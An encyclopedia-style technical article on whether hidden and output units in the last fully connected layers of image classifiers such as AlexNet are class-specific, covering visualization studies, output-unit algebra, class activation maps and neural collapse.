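# Class-specific units in the final fully connected layers of image classifiers

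## What the claim says and which layers it is about

An image classifier is a program that gives a photograph a label, such as "tiger shark" or "school bus", from a fixed list. The classifiers whose inner workings researchers have studied most are convolutional neural networks, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has many small computing elements, or units, that turn the numbers from the layer below into new numbers. A class-specific unit responds strongly to pictures of a single category and weakly or not at all to everything else. The last layer has one unit for each category by design. Researchers disagree about whether the layers just before it also contain class-specific units.

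The claim that units in the final fully connected layers are class-specific grows out of a familiar account of how image classifiers recognize things. In LeCun, Bengio and Hinton's (2015) review for *Nature*, the first layer typically detects edges at particular orientations and places, and the second detects motifs, meaning particular arrangements of edges. The third layer "may" assemble motifs into parts of familiar objects, and later layers would detect objects as combinations of parts. Popular retellings omit the hedges and add that each unit in the last fully connected layers, the ones nearest the output, stands for a whole category.

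*Learned Features*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, describes the last stages of the feature hierarchy differently. In its account, objects and parts of objects already appear in the last convolutional layers, and the fully connected layers learn to link those features to the classes. A layer could do this without having any unit that represents a tiger shark. Molnar also warns readers not to think they understand a network because they believe they saw neuron 349 in layer 7 respond to daisies.

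### The layers of AlexNet

Much of the evidence comes from one network, AlexNet, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. A group of such networks won the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million labelled examples. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) focused on AlexNet because so many others had already measured its single units.

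AlexNet has eight layers with adjustable weights, five convolutional and three fully connected. Its input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Each convolutional layer applies filters, which are small grids of weights. The network places a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each value in the patch by the corresponding weight, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero. It repeats this across the image. The first layer has 96 filters, each 11 pixels wide, and moves them four pixels at a time. Each filter produces a map of responses that shows where in the image its pattern occurs, and a filter and its map together count as one unit. Later convolutional layers process the maps below them in the same way. After some of the layers, a pooling step keeps only the largest response in each small neighbourhood, so the exact position of a pattern matters less.

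The fifth and last convolutional layer, conv5, has 256 filters. After pooling, each of its maps measures 6 by 6, which makes 9,216 numbers in all. They go to fc6, the first fully connected layer, so named because each of its 4,096 units receives every one of those numbers. The activation of a unit in fc6 is

max(0, **w** · **x** + *b*),

where **x** is the list of incoming numbers, **w** is the unit's own list of weights (its weight vector) and *b* is a constant. The next layer, fc7, applies the same operation to the output of fc6 with another 4,096 units. The activations of fc7 form the feature vector, and nothing else about the image reaches the output layer, fc8. That layer has 1,000 output units, one per category, and each computes a class score, or logit. A final step, softmax, turns the scores *z* into probabilities that add up to one:

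*p*(class *c*) = exp(*z*<sub>c</sub>) / Σ<sub>k</sub> exp(*z*<sub>k</sub>).

Every unit before fc8 is a hidden unit, including those in fc6 and fc7.

| Layer | Units | Weights in the layer | What each unit produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 | 256 | 0.4 million | a map of responses |
| fc6 | 4,096 | 37.7 million | one number |
| fc7 | 4,096 | 16.8 million | one number |
| fc8 | 1,000 | 4.1 million | one class score |

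Researchers sometimes speak of the "filters" of a fully connected layer, although nothing slides over the input there as it does in a convolutional layer. The term still applies because a unit in fc6 is equivalent to a convolutional filter as large as the whole stack of maps below it, 6 by 6 by 256. A filter of that size fits in only one position, so it produces one number instead of a map. In both kinds of layer, the incoming weights determine which pattern makes a unit respond. For a unit in fc7 or fc8, "filter" means its weight vector.

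Many later networks have no counterpart to fc6 and fc7. ResNet, a widely used design from 2015, averages each of its last convolutional response maps over all image positions. These averages form its feature vector, which goes directly to the output layer, the only fully connected layer in the network. Findings about hidden fully connected units in AlexNet and similar networks, such as VGG-16, therefore do not automatically apply to ResNet.

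### Where the picture of edges, parts and objects comes from

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2014) contains the best-known pictures of how features progress from layer to layer. Zeiler and Fergus trained a network closely resembling AlexNet and built a second network that runs its operations backwards. To examine one activation, they set all the others in its layer to zero and passed the remaining one through the second network. At each stage they undid the pooling using a record of where each maximum was, set negative values to zero, and applied the same filters in transposed form. This produces an image, at the input, of the structure that caused the activation. For randomly selected units in each layer, they showed these images for the nine strongest activations across the validation set, next to the patches of photograph that produced them.

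Units in layer 2 responded to corners and combinations of edge and colour, and those in layer 3 to textures such as mesh and to printed text. Layer 4 was more class-specific, with units for dog faces and birds' legs. Layer 5 units responded to entire objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in varied poses. One layer 5 unit fits this progression from simple features to whole objects poorly. The patches that excited it most seemed to have little in common, but the reconstructions showed that it was responding to the grass behind the objects.

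These pictures are good evidence for the lower levels of the hierarchy but much weaker evidence for the top level, because they stop at layer 5, the last convolutional layer, and include no unit from a fully connected layer. A unit's nine strongest activations also show only what it responds to most strongly. A unit whose top nine images all show keyboards may ignore most other keyboards, or respond almost as strongly to typewriters.

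Zeiler and Fergus also tested the hidden fully connected layers by removing them and retraining the network from scratch. Their copy of AlexNet had a top-5 error of 18.1%, meaning that the correct label was not among the network's five most probable ones for 18.1% of images. The error was 18.4% without fc7 and 22.4% without both fc6 and fc7, although those two layers hold most of the network's weights. Removing two middle convolutional layers raised the error about as much, to 22.1%, and removing all four layers raised it to 50.1%. Convolutional features can evidently give an output layer most of the information it needs. This is only moderate evidence against the idea that categories first emerge in fc6 and fc7, because a network trained without those layers may develop different convolutional features to compensate.

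In a further test, Zeiler and Fergus kept their trained network fixed and fitted a simple linear classifier to the activations of one layer at a time, using other photo collections. On Caltech-101, which has about a hundred categories, accuracy was 86.2% with layer 5 and 85.5% with layer 7. On Caltech-256, which has more categories, it was 65.6% with layer 5 and 71.7% with layer 7. The fully connected layers seem to make some categories easier to separate, but the test did not measure whether any single unit is responsible.

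### Output units and hidden units

People who say that the last fully connected layers represent whole categories are usually making two claims, one about the output units and one about the hidden units below them.

Training guarantees the part of the claim about output units. Each training image has a label, which is in effect a list of 1,000 numbers with a one in the correct category's position and zeros everywhere else. Training adjusts the weights of the whole network to raise the average log-probability of the correct label. If tiger sharks are fourth on the list, every training photograph of a tiger shark pushes the fourth output unit's score up relative to the other 999. Nothing about that unit suited it to tiger sharks beforehand, and a different unit would have been assigned to them if the categories had been in another order. Training guarantees this assignment, but not that the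 network will classify images correctly. Krizhevsky and colleagues reported that AlexNet's most probable label was wrong for 37.5% of test images from the 2010 contest.

No label specifies what a unit in fc6 or fc7 should do. Training adjusts the unit's weights only to improve the scores in fc8, and very different arrangements of hidden units can produce the same scores. Molnar describes an experiment from the work on Network Dissection, a method that matches convolutional units with concepts that people have marked in photographs. Replacing the 256 units of a conv5 layer with 256 mixtures of those units left the network's performance unchanged, but fewer of the mixtures matched a concept. A network can therefore classify equally well with units that are harder to interpret, and high accuracy is no evidence that its hidden units are class-specific. The experiment also partly supports the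 popular account, because the original units matched human concepts better than the mixtures did, although nobody had specified that they should.

AlexNet's conv5 has 256 filters for 1,000 categories, so at most about a quarter of the categories could have their own filter. Layers fc6 and fc7 each have enough units for four per category, but whether training assigns them that way can only be found by measurement. Studies of selectivity usually leave out the output layer for this reason. Gale and colleagues measured thousands of AlexNet's hidden units and found no perfect detector among them.

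### One unit or many

A layer can represent a category with dedicated units, which researchers call a localist code, or with a pattern of activity across units, which they call a distributed code. *The Theory of Localist Representation and of a Purely Abstract Cognitive System* (2017), by Asim Roy, who defends localist coding in the brain, gives the usual definitions. In a distributed code, several units together represent a concept and each also helps represent other concepts, so an observer cannot interpret one unit without knowing what the others are doing. In a localist code, one unit has a meaning on its own, although several units may share the same meaning. Under the strict test used by Gale and colleagues, a unit is localist for a class if every image of that class activates it more strongly than any image from outside the class. A layer can carry plenty of information about categories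 even if none of its units passes that test. Either kind of code could explain why Krizhevsky and colleagues, searching for the training images whose feature vectors were closest to that of a test image, retrieved dogs for a dog and elephants for an elephant, in a variety of poses.

Neuroscientists have argued over the same choice for decades under the name of the "grandmother cell", a neuron that responds to one particular person or object. *The Value of Failure in Science*, a 2019 history of the idea, traces the name to a joke in a 1969 lecture at MIT, in which Jerome Lettvin told of a fictional Russian surgeon who removed the cells that encoded a patient's mother and then moved on to grandmother cells. In 1972 Horace Barlow seriously proposed a similar idea, that a small number of highly selective neurons carry what an animal perceives. Roy (2013), in *An extension of the localist representation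 theory*, counts Barlow and the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers among those who hold that grandmother cells exist, and David Plaut, James McClelland and Rodrigo Quian Quiroga among the opponents. Bowers also helped test AlexNet. His group had earlier found hidden units that were perfectly selective for single letters or words in small recurrent networks, which process items in sequence. The units appeared when the network had to recall a series of words but not when it learned letters or words one at a time. Training can therefore produce localist hidden units, at least in small networks with a task of that kind.

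### Four questions about a unit

A unit would represent a category fully if the answer to each of these questions were yes:

- Does it respond only to its class?
- Does it respond to every member of the class?
- Does recognition of the class depend on it?
- Is what it encodes the object itself?

A unit that responds only to its class may still miss many images of that class. For example, a unit might respond to school buses seen from the front and to nothing else, missing every bus in profile. Another unit might respond to large yellow surfaces, which would include nearly all school buses but also many lemons. Researchers measure both kinds of error by choosing an activation threshold. Precision is the share of images above the threshold that belong to the class, and recall is the share of images in the class that are above the threshold. Raising the threshold usually improves precision but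 lowers recall, so a high value of one means little without the other.

Both measures describe what a unit correlates with. Researchers use ablation to test whether recognition depends on the unit. They switch it off, usually by setting its activation to zero, and check which classes the network then recognizes less well. Ablating a unit that correlates strongly with a class may make no difference, because the next layer gives the unit little weight or because other units carry the same information. Zeiler and Fergus found a related mismatch when they slid a grey square over test photographs and watched the network's output. In a photograph labelled "car wheel", the most active unit in layer 5 responded to text on the car, while the probability of the correct label depended mostly on the wheel.

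Whether a unit encodes the object itself is the hardest of the four to settle with ordinary photographs, because objects tend to appear with the same things around them. Molnar gives the example of a unit whose most strongly activating images all show a dog with a tennis ball. Nobody can tell from those images alone whether the unit responds to the dog, the ball or both. Telling them apart requires images of the object without its usual surroundings, or of the surroundings without the object. If every shark photograph in a collection shows open blue water and no other photograph does, a unit that detects blue water could pass the other three tests.

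## How an output unit adds up features into a class score

The output unit for a category *c* turns the feature vector **h** into that category's score with one weighted sum:

*z*<sub>c</sub> = **w**<sub>c</sub> · **h** + *b*<sub>c</sub> = *w*<sub>c1</sub>*h*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>c2</sub>*h*<sub>2</sub> + … + *b*<sub>c</sub>.

Each *w*<sub>cj</sub> is the unit's weight for feature *j*, and *b*<sub>c</sub> is a constant, the bias. Softmax then turns each score into a probability, *p*<sub>c</sub>, by dividing exp(*z*<sub>c</sub>) by the sum of the exponentials of all the class scores.

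In AlexNet, the weighted sum has 4,096 products, one for each unit in fc7, although researchers can also train output layers that use only a few features per class. The activations of fc7 are never negative, so a feature can lower a class's score only through a negative weight, and a feature with zero activation adds nothing to any score.

### A worked example

This example uses a network with three classes and four features, which measure stripes, hooves, mane and grass. The biases are zero, and all the numbers are invented. The features of a real network seldom have such clear meanings.

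| Category | Stripes | Hooves | Mane | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Horse | −0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Tiger | 0.9 | −0.7 | −0.2 | 0 |

Suppose a photograph of a striped animal has the feature vector (3, 2, 1, 2). Its zebra score is 1.0 × 3 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 4.9. The same calculation gives 0.7 for horse and 1.1 for tiger. Softmax turns these scores into about 96% for zebra, 2% for tiger and 1% for horse.

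A photograph with no stripes that produces a much stronger response to hooves, (0, 7, 1, 2), also has a zebra score of 4.9 (0.6 × 7 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2). But horse now scores 7.6 and tiger −5.1, so the network gives horse about 94% and zebra 6%.

The zebra unit has the same value for both photographs because it adds up its features, so stronger evidence of hooves can make up for missing stripes. The two photographs can't be told apart from that unit alone. The network distinguishes them by comparing class scores, with zebra leading by 3.8 in one photograph and trailing by 2.7 in the other. An output unit can therefore respond strongly to images outside its class even when the network labels those images correctly.

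Real output units also give similar scores to very different images. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) started from an image that strongly excited one output unit of a 50-layer ResNet and searched for images as different from it as possible that kept the unit's response close to the original. For 77 output units of a network trained to resist small manipulations of its input, the new images lowered the response by 34% on average. The images changed mainly in brightness and contrast, in texture, or in pose, depending on the layer in which the researchers measured the difference.

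The scores in that experiment were only roughly equal, and they came from one unit at a time. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) reports a more extreme result from networks that allow exact control over the scores. Images with completely different content had the same scores for all 10 or all 1,000 categories, so comparing scores cannot tell them apart either.

### Only differences between scores matter

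Because softmax compares scores, it ignores any amount that they all have in common. Suppose someone adds the same vector **v** to the weights of every category. Each score then rises by **v** · **h**, which may vary from image to image but is the same for every category, and it cancels:

exp(*z*<sub>c</sub> + **v** · **h**) / Σ<sub>k</sub> exp(*z*<sub>k</sub> + **v** · **h**) = exp(*z*<sub>c</sub>) / Σ<sub>k</sub> exp(*z*<sub>k</sub>).

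In the invented example, **v** could be the zebra's weights with their signs reversed. The zebra's weights then become (0, 0, 0, 0), the horse's (−1.8, 0.3, 0.4, 0.1) and the tiger's (−0.1, −1.3, −0.5, −0.2). The striped photograph now scores 0 for zebra, −4.2 for horse and −3.8 for tiger, and the zebra's probability is still 96%. With all its weights at zero, the zebra unit gives every image the same score, yet the network recognizes zebras exactly as well as before. The horse's weight of −1.8 now reflects what the network learned about stripes.

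An output unit's weights describe how its class differs from the other classes on the list, rather than the class in itself. Hooves help to tell zebras from tigers but not from horses, so the same zebra photographs could lead to different weights if the list included different animals. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) therefore treats the scores for each input as defined only up to a shared constant, which leaves 999 independent differences per image when there are 1,000 classes.

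The ambiguity matters to anyone who tries to interpret a filter. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) compared two output layers that differed only by such a shift and so made identical predictions. They used a method that passes a class score backwards through the network and divides it among the pixels. When they tested it on grids of photographs from different categories, 65.7% of the positive evidence fell on the photograph of the right category for one output layer and 11.9% for the other.

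Training can remove the ambiguity by treating each category as a separate yes-or-no question. Under this loss, called binary cross-entropy, adding the same amount to every score raises the penalty for every category absent from the image. Gairola and colleagues trained output layers with each loss on the same fixed features. For features from DINO, a method that trains a network without labels, the share of evidence in the right place rose from 52% with the usual loss to 92% with binary cross-entropy. In their tests on vision transformers, another kind of image network, accuracy changed by little more than a percentage point. The improvement held for most ways of tracing the evidence, but Grad-CAM, a widely used one, showed no consistent gain on conventional networks. How class-specific an output unit looks therefore depends partly on the loss, even when the features are identical.

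### How training images make up a filter

The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Let *y*<sub>ic</sub> be 1 if training image *i* belongs to category *c* and 0 otherwise. The loss for that image is

*L*<sub>i</sub> = −Σ<sub>c</sub> *y*<sub>ic</sub> log *p*<sub>ic</sub> = −Σ<sub>c</sub> *y*<sub>ic</sub> *z*<sub>ic</sub> + log Σ<sub>k</sub> exp(*z*<sub>ik</sub>).

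To see how the loss changes with one score, differentiate both terms. The left one gives −*y*<sub>ic</sub>. The right one gives exp(*z*<sub>ic</sub>) / Σ<sub>k</sub> exp(*z*<sub>ik</sub>), which is the probability *p*<sub>ic</sub>. Since the score is **w**<sub>c</sub> · **h**<sub>i</sub> + *b*<sub>c</sub>, the chain rule then multiplies the result by the feature vector:

∂*L*<sub>i</sub>/∂*z*<sub>ic</sub> = *p*<sub>ic</sub> − *y*<sub>ic</sub>, and so ∂*L*<sub>i</sub>/∂**w**<sub>c</sub> = (*p*<sub>ic</sub> − *y*<sub>ic</sub>) **h**<sub>i</sub>.

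Training moves the weights in the opposite direction, so each image adds a small multiple of (*y*<sub>ic</sub> − *p*<sub>ic</sub>) **h**<sub>i</sub> to the filter of category *c*. If the striped photograph is labeled "zebra", the network already gives the correct category a probability of 96%, so the step adds only 0.036 times the photograph's features to the zebra filter. It subtracts 0.022 times them from the tiger filter and 0.014 times them from the horse filter, all scaled by the step size. If the photograph without stripes shows a zebra covered in mud, the network gave zebra only 6%, so the step adds 0.94 times the features to the zebra filter and subtracts almost exactly as much from the horse filter.

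Most training also includes weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. If the penalty is (λ/2) Σ<sub>c</sub> ‖**w**<sub>c</sub>‖², it contributes λ**w**<sub>c</sub> to the gradient. At a stationary point, where the gradient is zero and training has nothing left to change, the two parts cancel:

(1/*N*) Σ<sub>i</sub> (*p*<sub>ic</sub> − *y*<sub>ic</sub>) **h**<sub>i</sub> + λ**w**<sub>c</sub> = 0,

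where *N* is the number of training images. Rearranging gives the filter itself:

**w**<sub>c</sub> = (1/λ*N*) Σ<sub>i</sub> (*y*<sub>ic</sub> − *p*<sub>ic</sub>) **h**<sub>i</sub>.

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, proved this result with a slightly different penalty, which replaces λ with 2λ. The zebra filter is a weighted sum of the feature vectors of training images. Zebra photographs enter with a plus sign, and each counts for more the further its zebra probability falls short of 100%. Other photographs enter with a minus sign, in proportion to their zebra probability. A horse that the network half mistakes for a zebra therefore counts heavily, while an easily recognized zebra or a teapot with a zebra probability near zero hardly counts. In many networks, a class's weights come to line up with its average feature vector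 late in training, but the formula alone does not imply this.

The formula also shows which of the equivalent sets of weights results from training with decay. For each image, the differences *y*<sub>ic</sub> − *p*<sub>ic</sub> add up to zero across the categories, so the filters of all the categories also add up to zero. The score from each filter is then relative to the average of all categories. In the invented example, this would reduce the zebra filter's weight for a mane from 0.3 to 0.03, because a mane barely separates zebras from the average of zebras, horses and tigers.

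Putting the formula for the filter back into the score gives

*z*<sub>c</sub> = *b*<sub>c</sub> + (1/λ*N*) Σ<sub>i</sub> (*y*<sub>ic</sub> − *p*<sub>ic</sub>) **h**<sub>i</sub> · **h**.

A new image's score for a category is a weighted sum of its similarities to all the training images. Yeh and colleagues call training images with positive weights excitatory and those with negative weights inhibitory. In a network trained on animal photographs, the training images that most lowered one rhino photograph's rhino score included similar-looking photographs of elephants and zebras.

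Yeh and colleagues examined a network that misclassified 15 of 181 test photographs of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four training images were among those that most strongly lowered the antelope score. Each of the four contained antelopes but was labeled as another animal in the picture, such as a zebra or an elephant, so training had subtracted features of pictures containing antelopes from the antelope filter. The researchers blame such images for the errors. That is plausible, but only retraining with better labels could confirm it.

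The formula describes a filter exactly only at a stationary point, which ordinary training rarely reaches. *PARIS* (2025) uses a related formula, for an output layer fitted by least squares, to decide which training examples to discard. According to the paper, the weights a network learns may differ from the ideal ones. Yeh and colleagues dealt with this problem by training the output layer further, with weight decay, to reproduce the original network's predictions. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, the predictions they rebuilt from training images correlated almost perfectly with the network's.

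That extra training is reliable because it leaves the features fixed. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) notes that fitting an output layer with cross-entropy is a convex problem when the features are fixed, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. Weight decay also makes the best set of weights unique, so the features and labels determine every output filter regardless of the initial weights.

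Yeh and colleagues say that weight decay does not reduce accuracy, but *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples* (2021) reports that a ten-category network had 94–96% accuracy with weight decay and above 99% without it. How much accuracy drops presumably depends on how strong the weight decay is and which layers it covers.

### The same sum at each position in the image

In networks such as ResNet, each feature is the average of a response map, so it is possible to split a class score by position. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, named this technique class activation mapping. Let *f*<sub>k</sub>(*x*, *y*) be the response of unit *k* in the last convolutional layer at position (*x*, *y*), and let *P* be the number of positions. Feature *k* is then (1/*P*) Σ<sub>x,y</sub> *f*<sub>k</sub>(*x*, *y*). Putting this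 into the score and changing the order of the sums gives, with the bias left out,

*z*<sub>c</sub> = (1/*P*) Σ<sub>x,y</sub> *M*<sub>c</sub>(*x*, *y*), where *M*<sub>c</sub>(*x*, *y*) = Σ<sub>k</sub> *w*<sub>ck</sub> *f*<sub>k</sub>(*x*, *y*).

The class activation map, *M*<sub>c</sub>, is the result of applying the output unit's filter at each position separately. The map's average is the class score. Researchers enlarge the map to the size of the photograph and overlay it as a heatmap.

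Suppose the response maps for the striped photograph in the invented example have only four positions. The responses to (stripes, hooves, mane, grass) are (4, 0, 4, 0) at the head, (8, 0, 0, 0) at the flank, (0, 8, 0, 2) at the legs and (0, 0, 0, 6) on the ground. Their average is (3, 2, 1, 2), as before.

| Position | Zebra map | Horse map | Tiger map | Zebra minus tiger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 5.2 | −0.4 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
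| Flank | 8.0 | −6.4 | 7.2 | 0.8 |
| Legs | 5.2 | 7.8 | −5.6 | 10.8 |
| Ground | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Average | 4.9 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 3.8 |

The zebra map is strongest at the flank. It shows exactly where the zebra score comes from, and it differs from the other categories' maps for the same image and features. Zhou and colleagues also found that maps differed by category in a real photograph of a domed building. The map for "dome" was strongest on the round upper part, and the map for "palace" was strongest on the flat part below.

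Such maps can also locate objects. Zhou and colleagues drew a box around the largest connected area in which a map exceeded 20% of its maximum. An adapted version of GoogLeNet, a 2014 network, had an error rate of 43% on validation images, where an error meant that none of its five best guesses had both the right label and an accurate box. A more elaborate method of choosing boxes lowered the error to 37.1% on the test images. AlexNet's error was lower still, at 34.2%, but it had been trained on images with boxes already drawn, while the adapted GoogLeNet was trained with labels alone.

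The original AlexNet has no class activation maps because its output weights apply to the units of fc7, which have no spatial positions. To produce them, Zhou and colleagues had to replace everything after conv5 with a new convolutional layer, average pooling and a new output layer. The share of validation images whose most probable label was wrong rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, then fell to 44.9% when they added two more convolutional layers.

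A class activation map explains only one class's score, but recognition depends on the differences between scores. In the table, the flank contributes most to the zebra score but almost as much to the tiger score. The legs contribute most to the difference between the two scores. After the shift, the zebra filter is all zeros, so the zebra map is blank even though the probabilities have not changed.

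Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in *Finer-CAM* using two blue birds, the Blue Grosbeak and the Grandala. The maps for the two species were nearly identical and covered the blue body. When they mapped the difference between the two scores instead, the wings stood out, and the birds differ mainly in wing colour. They also hid the 5% of pixels that each kind of map ranked highest and measured how much confidence in the right species fell relative to the most similar species. On a collection of 525 bird species, the relative drop was 0.192 with difference maps and 0.174 with ordinary ones, a small improvement. By default, they subtract only 60% of the other species' weights, which leaves 40% of any arbitrary shift in the map, and removing the shift completely requires subtracting the full weights.

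Another remedy is to explain the probability instead of the score. The gradient of log *p*<sub>c</sub> with respect to the features is **w**<sub>c</sub> − Σ<sub>k</sub> *p*<sub>k</sub>**w**<sub>k</sub>, the class's filter minus the probability-weighted average of all the classes' filters. Adding the same vector to every filter does not change this difference. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) confirms that tracing evidence back from the probability produces such a weighted contrast.

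Enlarging the map also assumes that each position in it reflects only the part of the photograph beneath it. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls this "a huge leap of trust", but accepts a rough match because convolutional layers preserve spatial order. Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, tested the assumption by altering a photograph in small steps to push the activations at one map position towards zero, and recording which pixels changed. With a 101-layer ResNet and a photograph of a bear, some positions depended mainly on the head or an ear, while others depended on the whole body and the background. A bright patch over the bear's back may therefore reflect evidence from elsewhere in the photograph.

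Extending the technique to other networks can also break the exact link with the score. *Grad-CAM* (2016) works without average pooling because it replaces the output weights with gradients averaged over each response map. Draelos and Carin (2020) prove in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* that Grad-CAM gives the same picture as class activation mapping when a network ends in average pooling and a single fully connected layer. In networks without average pooling, a feature can have a different weight at each position, and averaging those weights may highlight places that did not raise the score.

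In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a version of VGG-16 in which the lower nine of the 14 rows in the last response maps had no connection to later layers. As a result, the bottom 24% of each photograph could not affect any score. The correct label was still among the network's five highest-scoring classes for 87.0% of images. Grad-CAM nevertheless highlighted objects in that bottom 24%.

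## When a class's weights match the average of its images

Late in training, an output filter often aligns with the average feature vector of its class. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, named this process neural collapse. When collapse is complete, the filter points in the same direction as the class average minus the average of all classes.

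### The four parts of neural collapse

Training usually continues after the network labels every training image correctly, because the loss keeps falling as the probabilities of the correct labels approach 100%. Papyan and colleagues call this stretch the terminal phase of training. Let **μ**<sub>c</sub> be the class mean, the average feature vector of the training images in class *c*, and let **μ**<sub>G</sub> be the average over all classes. The centred class mean is **m**<sub>c</sub> = **μ**<sub>c</sub> − **μ**<sub>G</sub>. Four things then happen together:

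- The feature vectors of each class shrink towards their class mean, until the spread within classes is tiny compared with the distances between class means.
- The centred means approach equal lengths and equal angles, with every pair as far apart as possible.
- Each filter lines up with its class's centred mean, so that **w**<sub>c</sub> approaches *a* **m**<sub>c</sub>, with the same positive number *a* for every class.
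- The network's decision comes to agree with a simple rule, which is to choose the class whose mean is nearest to the image's feature vector.

Centring determines the angle. Suppose there are *K* centred means of length 1, and every pair has the same cosine. The squared length of their sum is then *K* + *K*(*K* − 1) cos θ. Centred means add up to zero, so

*K* + *K*(*K* − 1) cos θ = 0, and so cos θ = −1/(*K* − 1).

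With three classes, the cosine is −1/2 and the means point 120 degrees apart. With ten classes, the angle is about 96 degrees. With 1,000 classes, the cosine is −1/999 and the angle is 90.06 degrees, so the means are almost perpendicular. Mathematicians call this arrangement a simplex equiangular tight frame. It needs at least *K* − 1 dimensions for *K* classes. AlexNet's 4,096 features are enough for 1,000 classes, but ResNet-18's 512 features are not.

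At complete collapse, an output unit has only two values on the training images. If the biases subtract the overall mean, the unit for class *c* gives an image the score *a* **m**<sub>c</sub> · (**h** − **μ**<sub>G</sub>). Suppose the centred means have length 1 and *a* is 10. With three classes, the unit's score is 10 for every training image of its own class and −5 for every other. With 1,000 classes, the scores are 10 and about −0.01. Any threshold between the two scores gives the unit perfect precision and recall on the training images.

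With 1,000 classes, those scores give the correct label a probability of 95.7%. Doubling *a* raises it to 99.9998%. Training can therefore keep lowering the loss by lengthening the vectors, without changing the angles between them.

The nearest-mean rule follows from the other three parts. The squared distance from an image's features to a class mean is

‖**h** − **μ**<sub>c</sub>‖² = ‖**h** − **μ**<sub>G</sub>‖² − 2 **m**<sub>c</sub> · (**h** − **μ**<sub>G</sub>) + ‖**m**<sub>c</sub>‖².

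The term ‖**h** − **μ**<sub>G</sub>‖² is the same for every class, and so is ‖**m**<sub>c</sub>‖² when the means have equal lengths. Only the middle term differs between classes, and it is proportional to the class score, so the class with the highest score also has the nearest mean.

Papyan and colleagues studied a simple model that limits the length of class means and adds random noise to each feature vector. They proved that, as the noise shrinks, errors vanish faster with the even arrangement than with any other.

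The definition does not constrain individual hidden units. Rotating all the means and filters together leaves every length, angle and score unchanged, so even in a fully collapsed network, a class mean could lie along one unit or spread over thousands.

### How closely trained networks approach it

Papyan and colleagues trained VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks on seven image collections, ranging from handwritten digits to ImageNet. They gave every class the same number of training images and trained 480 networks, most of them to compare learning rates. Across network types and image collections, the lengths and angles became more equal, the filters moved closer to the class means, and the spread within classes shrank. These changes continued well after the networks had fitted the training images.

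Some labels in these datasets are wrong, which can prevent networks from reaching 100% training accuracy. The researchers therefore set the start of the terminal phase at 99.9% training accuracy, or 99.6% for ImageNet. They trained their ImageNet networks for 300 epochs (passes through the training images).

Accuracy on new images rose between the start of the terminal phase and the end of training in 18 of the 21 combinations of network and collection, with a median gain of 0.35 percentage points. Two of the three exceptions were on ImageNet, where ResNet fell from 65.4% to 64.5% and DenseNet from 65.0% to 62.4% as collapse progressed, while VGG improved from 47.3% to 50.1%. The ImageNet evidence for collapse therefore comes from networks that were less accurate than usual, probably because the researchers used only 600 images per class, about half of those available, and did not vary them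 with random crops or flips.

Han, Papyan and Donoho (2022), in *Neural Collapse Under MSE Loss*, found the same four changes on five smaller collections when the networks minimized squared error instead of the usual cross-entropy. They also noted that the spread within classes never reached zero, so collapse is a limit that networks approach.

Collapse can also occur in layers before the last hidden layer. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) tracked collapse in a small network with three fully connected hidden layers as it trained on handwritten digits. The last hidden layer collapsed earliest and most, and the one nearest the input collapsed least.

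Sciandra, Fonio and Esposito (2026), in *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training*, used this pattern to shorten networks. After each epoch they measured the ratio of within-class to between-class spread in every layer. During training, the ratio tended to rise in the early layers and fall in the later ones. Once these trends had held for 15 epochs, they cut off the later layers, attached a new output layer and continued training. The shorter networks were about as accurate as the full ones. Zeiler and Fergus's AlexNet lost only 0.3 points without fc7, which is also consistent with late layers mostly tightening classes the network can already separate.

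### When collapse occurs and when it does not

Recent work shows that collapse depends on details of training that earlier theories left out. *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes, across more than 3,900 training runs. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes steps proportional to the gradient. Adam rescales the step for each weight by the recent size of its gradients. Both usually add weight decay, which shrinks the weights, to the gradient. AdamW works like Adam but applies weight decay directly to the weights.

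The table shows how far three measures of non-collapse fell over the training of a nine-layer ResNet on small pictures of clothing.

| Optimizer | Spread within classes | Deviation from even arrangement | Mismatch of filters and means |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | −99.3% | −63.0% | −75.1% |
| Adam | −99.5% | −63.9% | −79.5% |
| AdamW | −97.2% | −32.4% | −45.2% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that AdamW does not produce neural collapse. The table supports this for the arrangement of the classes and the alignment of the filters, but AdamW still removed nearly all the spread within classes.

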